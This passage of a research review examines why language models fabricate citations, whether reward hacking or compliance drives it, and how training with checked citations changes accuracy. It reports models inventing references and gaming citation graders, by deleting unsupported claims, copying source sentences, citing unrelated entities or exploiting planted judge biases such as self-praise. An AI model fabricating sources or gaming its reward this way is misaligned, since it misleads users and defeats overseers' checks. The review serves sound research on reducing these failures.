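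A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that truncated inputs are common in training software, and that a reward model without the passage stands in for people without time to check long sources. They don't explain why the original paper left these details out. But a grader who can't see the source is realistic for citations, since many AI judges can't open the cited papers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training where neither the model nor the grader has the source text than about human feedback in general.

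### A direct test with 900 questions

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested fabricated citations directly. He pre-registered the study, publishing his hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

His 900 questions covered US federal court cases, scientific papers and medical papers in equal numbers. In each field, a third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and a third were about works he had made up, so they had no correct citation. To make sure the made-up works did not exist, he searched four databases and rejected any that closely resembled a real one.

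He put the questions to twelve open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Three are base models (Llama 3.1 with 8 and with 70 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion). The other nine are later versions of these, three for each, from successive stages of post-training (supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and a final stage). Comparing the versions of a model shows how it changes as training proceeds.

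Each model answered every question under four prompts, without web search:

- **Neutral:** the question alone.
- **Citations:** the question and a request for at least two academic citations in standard format.
- **Uncertainty allowed:** the question and a note that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation.
- **Longer answer:** the question and a request for at least three detailed paragraphs, with no mention of sources.

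This produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. A program looked up each citation in bibliographic and legal databases, and an LLM judge with web search reviewed those the program could not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fake.

### What happened when the prompt asked for citations

Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate from 34.2% of answers to 73.7% in post-trained models but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models. These estimates adjust for differences between models and questions. The unadjusted rates rose from 39.5% to 68.9% in post-trained models and fell from 15.8% to 2.5% in base models.

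A request for citations might raise the rate only because it leads to longer answers, which have more room for references. Asking post-trained models for a longer answer instead raised the rate to 45.5%, still 28 percentage points below the rate with the request for citations. Length therefore explains some of the increase but not most of it.

The effect of each prompt depended on the kind of question. This table combines base and post-trained models:

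| Question about | Neutral | Citations | Uncertainty allowed | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known work | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| An obscure work | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| A work that does not exist | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% | 68.1% |

Under the neutral prompt, fabrication rates rise with difficulty, as we would expect if missing knowledge causes fabrication. But asking for citations had its largest effect on questions about well-known works. This was also true for post-trained models alone, where the request multiplied the odds of a fabrication by about 10 for well-known works, 6 for obscure ones and 2.4 for works that don't exist. A plausible reason is that models are trying to comply with the request. A model may know the one famous paper that answers a question, but the prompt asks for at least two citations, so it has to find or invent another.

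The prompt's wording may also have encouraged models to invent citations on legal questions, where the rate rose from 17.9% to 53.7%, compared with rises of 10 to 11 points on scientific and medical questions. The natural source for a legal question is often a court decision, but the prompt asked for academic citations with authors, a title and a venue. A model that followed it literally would have had to find journal articles. Some of the difference may come from the checking, which was least reliable for court cases.

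The models fabricated much less on the harder questions when the prompt allowed uncertainty. For works that don't exist, the rate fell from 55.0% to 13.9%. The rate for well-known works fell by less than a third, while the other two fell by more than 70%, so the models were not simply citing less everywhere. They seem able to judge roughly when they lack a real reference, but usually don't act on this unless the prompt invites them to. This fits the argument that models learn to guess by default, but it also fits compliance, since the models were again doing what the prompt asked.

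The citation prompt may not raise fabrication more than the longer-answer prompt in commercial chatbots. In a pilot with one commercial model, a version of Claude Haiku, both prompts raised fabrication, but the longer-answer prompt raised it more. Naboulsi had planned to include commercial models in the main study but did not collect their answers.

### Why base models look better

Across all prompts, the three base models cited something in only 5 to 21% of answers. They mostly stopped citing when asked for sources, perhaps because a base model continues a text rather than carrying out a request. Their low fabrication rates therefore don't show that they are more careful.

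Naboulsi later added three models: Meta's own post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, and the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model. With these included, the post-trained models' fabrication rate rose from 35.2% to 74.9% when they were asked for citations, about the same increase as before. But the Qwen base model also fabricated more when asked for citations, with its rate rising from 47.8% to 71.7%, whereas the Llama 70B base model's rate had fallen from 23.0% to 0.2%.

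He doesn't know why Qwen behaved differently. Its original training text may have included many instructions followed by answers, which would have taught it to comply before any post-training. If Qwen had no training on human or AI preferences, its result shows that a model can fabricate citations on request without having been rewarded for answers that look good.

Including Qwen reduced the difference between post-trained and base models in how they responded to the request from 47.8 points to 41.5. Part of that difference arises because the study counts errors by answer, so each extra citation gives an answer another chance to count as fabricated. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the odds ratio for the difference fell from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no difference. He warns against treating the lower figure as the true effect, because the prompt itself asks for more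 citations.

### The rise begins before preference training

The fabrication rate rose most during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training begins. The next table shows how each model changed across the stages. The last row for each model is the second row divided by the first, which is approximately the share of answers with citations that included a fabricated one.

| Model | Share of answers | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Final |
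|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | With any citation | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| | With a fabricated citation | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| | Fabricated, among those citing | 44% | 58% | 64% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | With any citation | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| | With a fabricated citation | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| | Fabricated, among those citing | 48% | 43% | 48% | 48% |
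| OLMo 2 13B | With any citation | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |
| | With a fabricated citation | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| | Fabricated, among those citing | 62% | 62% | 65% | 64% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 60 to 68% of the total increase in fabricated citations, depending on the model. This is hard to explain if preference rewards are the main cause. Compliance is a better explanation, because supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to answer questions and follow instructions.

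Preference optimisation still added 12 to 16 points, so the table also partly supports the reward explanation. The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning could have had an indirect effect too. If they came from other models that had already learned to please graders, the new model would have copied their habits. The study did not examine these answers.

Among answers that included citations, the share with at least one fake barely changed between the base and final versions of OLMo 2 and the larger Llama model. Post-training made these models cite much more often, but their citations did not become noticeably less accurate. In the smaller Llama model, the share rose from 44% to 66%, so post-training may have made its citations less accurate as well as more frequent. The comparison is rough because the base models may cite on a different mix of questions, and the post-trained Llama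 models include more citations in each answer that has any.

The final stage added almost nothing to the rate. In the two Llama-based series, this stage used reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as a reward for a correct answer. This is close to the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues blame for guessing, yet it raised the rate by only 1.7 points in one model and did not raise it in the other. Benchmarks could still encourage guessing in other ways, for instance by influencing which example answers developers choose.

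### No extra rise on obscure works

Naboulsi's main prediction from the reward explanation was that post-training would raise fabrication faster on obscure works than on famous ones. A user can reasonably expect a real reference to an obscure work, but a model is unlikely to have memorised one, so the incentive to invent one should be strongest for these works.

Contrary to the prediction, fabrication did not rise faster for obscure works than for well-known ones during post-training. The rate on obscure works rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final versions, but it rose at a similar pace on well-known works. In the twelve original models, the odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as fast per stage for obscure works as for well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). Across all fifteen models, the figure was 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), so any real difference is probably a slightly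 faster rise for well-known works.

The first result was inconclusive because Naboulsi ran only 12 models instead of the 23 he had registered, which reduced the chance of detecting an effect of the expected size from 97.5% to 73%. He noticed the shortfall after seeing the result, then settled which models to add before collecting their answers. With 15 models, the chance was 83%, or 69% at the stricter threshold he used to account for multiple tests.

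The broad rise in fabrication counts against the idea that models learn to fabricate selectively, when real references are hardest to find. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a cruder reward caused the rise, because a grader that counted citations would reward them on every question, and fabrication would rise broadly. Naboulsi also suggests that the models may have acquired a general habit of fabricating, but he says this interpretation is not evidence. If the reward explanation fits both a concentrated and a broad rise, this comparison can't test it.

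### Would a careless grader prefer these answers?

Naboulsi also built a grader that used only four surface features of an answer: the number of citations, whether they followed a standard format, and whether the author names and publication venues looked plausible. It had no information about whether a citation was real. He trained it on answers from the two Llama-based series, then gave it 3,600 pairs of answers from OLMo 2. It rated the final version's answer above the base model's in 85.8% of pairs.

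The paper doesn't mention any human preferences in the grader's training data, and the grader may have learned only to recognise post-trained answers. Its choices would then show only that the two kinds of answers look different. Even so, a grader that counted citations would make much the same choices, since the final OLMo 2 cited something in 76% of answers and its base model in 5%. Search Arena found that some real voters also prefer answers with more citations.

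When both answers in a pair had the same number of citations, the preference for the post-trained answer fell to 51.6%. Naboulsi concludes that the grader rewards quantity, and that plausible formatting and names add almost nothing. The evidence for quantity is good, but this comparison doesn't rule out that appearance also matters. The grader had no preference in 856 of the 904 pairs, probably because neither answer contained any citations. In the other 48, it chose the post-trained answer 38 times.

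### Signals inside one model

In another experiment, Naboulsi looked for signs of fabrication in the numbers that the final version of the smaller Llama-based model computes while processing text. He used a probe, a simple classifier applied to those numbers. The probe's score runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means it ranks every fabricated item above every real one.

A probe trained on general true and false statements scored 0.947 on similar statements but 0.434 on citations, which was no better than chance. A probe trained on citations scored 0.886 on citations from questions it had not seen. A comparison based on question difficulty scored only 0.522, so the citation probe was not just detecting difficult questions.

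A simple program can use this model's internal state to detect many of its fabricated citations. A familiar reference may produce different activity from one the model is assembling for the first time. This doesn't mean that the model knows which citations are fake, and Naboulsi rejects that conclusion. But if larger models contain a similar signal, developers might be able to use it to warn users or train models to decline. Naboulsi had planned to test the 70-billion-parameter version, but it did not fit on his computer, and he ran even the smaller model in compressed form.

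### How reliable are the measurements?

The differences between prompts and stages are more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Naboulsi labelled 150 citations by hand and found that his checking system was right about 72% of the time, compared with 55% for a rule that called every citation real. About 22% of the citations the system labelled as fabricated were not. One false alarm is enough to mark an answer as fabricated, so answers with more citations were more likely to be miscounted. False alarms may therefore have inflated the effect of asking for citations.

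Another problem had the opposite effect. The program that searched the databases sometimes confirmed fake citations, including 8 of the 20 that Naboulsi checked by hand. He had the LLM judge review 6,852 of the confirmed citations and corrected the results. Without this correction, asking for citations raises the rate in post-trained models from 31.7% to 57.2% instead of from 34.2% to 73.7%, and the gap between the citation prompt and the longer-answer prompt shrinks from 28 points to 13. Both effects remain, but their size depends heavily on the judge.

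The judge also changed during the study. It classed 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated and about half of the remaining 15,480, although the mix of material was the same. Naboulsi could not find the reason. His tests gave no sign that the shift affected some training stages more than others. Only one test found a difference between prompts, and it came from the prompt that allowed uncertainty.

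The study is also a preprint by one author, who works at the consultancy Sparq, paid for the research himself and supplied all the human labels. Sparq is a partner of Anthropic, but he says it had no role in the work. The models have 8 to 72 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much more capable systems people now use.

The study also doesn't measure misrepresented sources. The judge was told to check whether a work exists and ignore whether it supports the claim, so a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't contain would count as correct. The results therefore can't explain the main failure of AI search engines.

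### Reward or compliance?

Naboulsi answers the question in his title with "possibly, but not proven". His study rules out missing knowledge as a complete explanation, because the same model with the same knowledge fabricates far more often under one prompt than another. As he says in his discussion, the study can't distinguish a learned preference for impressive citations from ordinary instruction-following.

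A grader who asks for two sources and receives two may reward the answer for following the request, for looking well researched, or for both. To measure how much the reward affects fabrication, researchers would have to train copies of the same model on the same questions and change only whether the grader checks the citations.

| Explanation | Prediction | Findings that fit | Findings against it, or missing tests |
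|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | More fabrication on obscure works, and a similar failure rate whenever the model cites | Under the neutral prompt, rates rise from 16% for well-known works to 55% for nonexistent ones. In two of three models, the share of citing answers with a fake barely changes. | The prompt alone can double the rate in the same models. |
| Grading favours guesses | References with little basis, and fewer when the prompt allows uncertainty | Allowing uncertainty cuts the rate for nonexistent works from 55% to 14%. | A training stage with verifiable rewards adds almost nothing. Nobody varied the grading. |
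| Training rewards the look of scholarship | A rise with preference training, answers that appeal to careless graders and, in the registered prediction, the fastest rise on obscure works | Preference optimisation adds 12 to 16 points. A grader that sees only surface features prefers post-trained answers 86% of the time. | Supervised fine-tuning adds 20 to 31 points first. Obscure works show no extra rise. Nobody varied the reward. |
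| The model complies with a request it cannot meet | A sharp rise when the prompt asks for sources, starting with supervised fine-tuning | The rate in post-trained models rises from 34% to 74% on request. Most of the increase across training comes with supervised fine-tuning. | Post-trained models also fabricate in 34% of answers to the question alone. No test separates compliance from reward. |

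## Does training on checked citations reduce the errors?

Models cite more accurately after training that rewards citations that pass a check. In the most detailed example, citation precision rose from 65% to 91%. But that training rewarded other qualities too, and the few comparisons that change only the citation reward give mixed results.

These experiments can help show what causes bad citations because they change the reward while leaving the model and its knowledge largely the same. If rewarding citations for how they look produces bad ones, rewarding accuracy should reduce them. A reduction would not prove that the earlier reward was the cause, however, because training can also teach a model a skill it never had.

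### When people judged the evidence

The idea predates commercial AI search engines. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) answered questions using a web browser. Its reward reflected which cited answers people preferred, according to *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). People could prefer an answer for its good evidence or for other reasons.

DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), made the check more explicit by marking its quotations in a special format, so that software could confirm that they matched the source word for word. People judged whether each quotation supported the answer, and DeepMind trained a reward model on their ratings. The system could also decline to answer when its best attempt got a low score from the reward model.

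Matching a quotation's words to its source rules out invented quotations, but an answer supported by a genuine quotation can still mislead. A quotation from the outdated article that Copilot cited on NATO's membership would have passed both of GopherCite's checks, because neither tests whether a source is current or represents the wider evidence fairly.

### How DR Tulu scores citations

Newer systems use an LLM judge instead of people. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an open deep-research agent with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate research sessions, most of them by GPT-5, and then went through reinforcement learning. The main reward depended on how well an answer met a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model wrote for each question after seeing search results. Smaller rewards covered format, searching and citations.

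The citation reward works as follows:

1. A program splits the answer into claims and lists the sources cited for each.
2. It looks up those sources among the passages that the agent retrieved while searching.
3. The judge decides whether the passages support the claim fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). A claim without a citation gets 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does.
4. The judge decides whether the passages are relevant to the claim (1) or not (0). A claim without a citation gets 1.
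5. The program takes the harmonic mean of the two scores for each claim, then averages the results over all claims.
6. The final reward is 0.6 times this average plus 0.4 times the share of cited sources that exist among the retrieved passages.

The invented answer about naps for nurses, which served earlier to explain citation recall and precision, would score like this:

| Claim | Support | Relevance | Combined |
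|---|---|---|---|
| A nap improves alertness. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Naps speed up reactions and lift mood. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The benefit lasts eight hours (the source gives two). | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Most hospitals have nap rooms (no source). | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nurses prefer twenty minutes (one good source, one about coffee). | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 0.6, so if all six sources are among the retrieved passages, the reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76. The source about coffee probably doesn't lower the reward, because the judge reads the passages for a claim together.

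This formula penalises fabricated citations more than misrepresented sources. An answer that cites real passages for claims they don't support still scores 0.4, while one that cites only invented sources for those claims scores 0. The judge also receives only the retrieved passage, so it can't detect whether the next paragraph of the source retracts the claim.

The next table shows the results on a benchmark of 100 questions about scientific literature.

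| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 65.3% | 90.5% |
| Citation recall | 51.6% | 71.6% |
| Rubric criteria met | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Precision of the answer's content | 91.0% | 98.8% |

The content scores rose along with the citation scores, so DR Tulu did not improve its citations simply by leaving things out. It probably didn't just learn to score well with one grader, since GPT-4.1-mini graded it in training and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded it on the benchmark. OpenAI's deep-research agent scored 77.4% for precision and 43.1% for recall, but the comparison favours DR Tulu because it provides the exact passage behind each claim, while OpenAI's agent provides only a link.

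### The same model with and without the check

Shao and colleagues also tested how much the citation reward contributed. After 650 training steps, they split one run into two, keeping the reward in one copy and removing it from the other. At step 1,300, the copy with the reward averaged 60.6 across four benchmarks and the copy without it averaged 61.2. On the science benchmark, they scored 86.4 and 86.7, respectively.

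They don't report citation scores for the two copies, but the overall score on the science benchmark is the average of the four measures in the table above. Even if the copy without the citation reward had perfect content scores, it must have averaged at least 73% on the two citation measures. The model averaged 58% on those measures before reinforcement learning, so most of the improvement in citations probably survived.

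But both copies had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so this comparison can't show how a model would cite if it had never received the reward. In the main run, Shao and colleagues switched the reward off at step 650 because the checks slowed training and no longer seemed to help. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. They don't say by how much, but the drop suggests that a model's citations can get worse without the reward.

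*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) more closely compares training with and without a check. The agents solve puzzles that take several searches, such as identifying a novelist from her birthplace, a prize she won and a film of her book (an invented example). A language model splits each puzzle into clues. To earn credit for a clue, the agent must name the people or things involved, cite pages that support the clue and connect it to the final answer.

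The researchers trained copies of the same 30-billion-parameter model on the same puzzles. They rewarded one copy only for the right final answer. For the other, 30% of the reward for a right answer depended on how many clues received credit. They compared the copies on puzzles that all the versions could solve, which averaged 10.1 clues.

| Version | Clues with all names given | Clues that the cited pages support | Pages cited |
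|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.0 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Reward for right answers only | 7.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Reward for right answers and supported clues | 8.2 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

Training that rewarded only right answers made the model's evidence worse. The model learned to guess the answer from a few clues without checking the rest. Among clues with all the names given, the share with support fell from about 78% to 71%, but it rose to 80% in the version rewarded for supported clues. This fits the argument that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing. Missing knowledge alone can't explain the difference, because all three versions came from the same model.

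The gain over the original model is small, at 0.4 clues, and Zhang and colleagues don't say how many puzzles it covers. The judge pools all the cited pages, so these figures don't measure citation precision in the usual sense. The judge seems reliable, since it agreed with a human review on 95.1% of 164 clues.

Neither study included a copy of its model that was rewarded for citations that merely looked good. The studies show that a reward can improve or damage a model's use of evidence, but not that rewarding impressive-looking references caused the errors in commercial products.

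### Which models can check citations?

The reliability of a citation check depends on the judge that performs it. Leung and colleagues at PwC tested eight language models on one long report covering 25 topics. They altered about 60% of its claims, for instance by changing a date, reversing cause and effect or linking to a page on the wrong subject. Six language models labelled each of the 624 pairs of claim and source, and a human reviewer corrected the labels and settled disagreements.

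No model was clearly best at deciding whether a source supported a claim. The eight models' F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted citations that are good with the share of good citations accepted, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 with overlapping margins of error. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. GPT-5-mini was best at judging whether a source was relevant, although it was the third-cheapest model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini had both helped to label the test, which may have raised their scores.

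Models with similar F1 scores can still make very different mistakes. According to the labels, about 115 of the 624 citations supported their claims and 509 did not. The published error rates for two of the judges imply roughly these counts:

| Judge | F1 | Good citations rejected | Bad citations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 21 of 115 | 71 of 509 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 54 of 115 | 12 of 509 |

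A judge like GPT-OSS-120B could teach a model to hedge or cite less, because it withholds the reward for nearly half of good citations. GPT-5.4-mini would reward more bad ones. Leung and colleagues conclude that judges mainly err by rejecting good citations, but GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted more than three times as many citations as it wrongly rejected. This is partly because the test contained over four times as many bad citations as good ones. In ordinary reports, where more citations are good, overly strict judges would do more harm.

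The test reuses the checking method from *Cited but Not Verified*, so overly strict judging may also have lowered the scores of the deep-research agents in that study. But a single report full of deliberate errors can't show how large the effect was.

A model can apparently learn from a judge no more capable than itself. In a shorter experiment, Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the model from which DR Tulu was built, instead of GPT models to write and apply the rubrics and check the citations. After 1,000 steps, the agent scored 85.3 on the science benchmark, compared with 85.8 with the GPT models. The weaker judge may be good enough because comparing a claim with a passage is easier than writing a good report.

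### How a model can satisfy the checker

A model can raise its citation score without making its answer more useful. Under DR Tulu's formula, the score for the answer about naps would rise from 0.76 to a perfect 1 if the model deleted the claims about the eight-hour benefit and the nap rooms. The score would also be 1 if the model deleted the claim about the nap rooms and corrected "eight hours" to "two hours", but only in this second version could a nurse read how long the benefit lasts.

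The model could keep the answer at its original length by adding safe remarks such as "night shifts can be tiring". A judge would probably decide that this needs no source and give it full marks. The model could also copy sentences from the sources, such as "Participants completed a reaction-time task after each nap". The citation would be perfect, but the reader would learn nothing about whether naps work.

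Rewarding content makes these tricks less effective. DR Tulu's rubric can require an answer to state how long the benefit lasts, and deleting the claim would then lower the total reward. During training, a language model also compares several answers to the same question and writes new criteria that penalize bad habits. Shao and colleagues say these criteria can suppress, for example, verbatim copying to raise citation precision.

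When Zhang and colleagues stopped requiring clues to connect to the final answer, a smaller version of their agent learned a less obvious trick. It named things that fitted individual clues but had nothing to do with its answer. In the puzzle about the novelist, it might cite one writer for the birthplace and another for the prize, each with a page that supports that clue. Its accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, was 15.1%, compared with 17.5% when the clues had to connect.

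They also ignored all but the first 20 links in an answer, so that an agent couldn't gain by citing huge numbers of pages. Accuracy fell on all four of their benchmarks when they based 50% of the reward on supported clues instead of 30%.

A judge's scores may also depend on features unrelated to accuracy. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such biases to test whether a model would exploit them. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on instruction-following tasks and health questions. An answer earned a bonus if it contained a chosen feature: particular words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout.

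In six of the eight combinations of task and feature, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478. On a health benchmark, ordinary training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The model tended to find a bonus sooner if the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. This pattern comes from six runs, none of which involved citations. If it also holds for citations, a model could quickly find a judge's preference for long reference lists, since well-researched answers often have them. A judge that reads the sources would reward padding less, but might still have other preferences that a model could exploit.

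### What the checking costs

Checking every citation during training requires many judgements. DR Tulu wrote 256 answers at each training step, and its finished version includes about 36 citations per answer on the science benchmark. If each citation belonged to a separate claim and needed two judgements, one step would require about 18,000 judgements. The full run took 70 days and about 27,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips used to train AI models), although the citation reward was active for only about a third of the steps.

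Training of this kind can take much less compute. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, started from the same Qwen3-8B model as DR Tulu and based 20% of the reward on citation quality throughout training. They report overall results comparable to DR Tulu's on three benchmarks after only 750 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. They say this is about one-thirteenth of what DR Tulu needed, but DR Tulu's published total is 36 times theirs, and the two teams used different chips.

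Zhu and colleagues saved time partly by collecting documents on a topic first, then writing a question and a rubric that those documents could answer. Training therefore wasted less effort on criteria that had little to do with the question. Their agent also searched a fixed local collection during training instead of the live web. Their overall results don't show how much the citation reward contributed.

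Most of the judge models tested by Leung and colleagues would cost far less than the most expensive one. Prices per decision varied 49-fold, and the more expensive models weren't consistently more accurate. A developer could also save money by checking only a sample of claims or turning off the reward for part of training, but DR Tulu's later drop in citation performance suggests that the checks would have to resume at some point.

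The developer pays for these checks only once, during training. Shao and colleagues estimate that DR Tulu, once trained, answers a question for about $0.002, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's deep-research agent. A company that can't retrain its model can use the extra instruction that Hirsch and colleagues tested, which costs almost nothing but raised citation recall by only about five points. Full reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's recall by 20 points, though on a different system and test.
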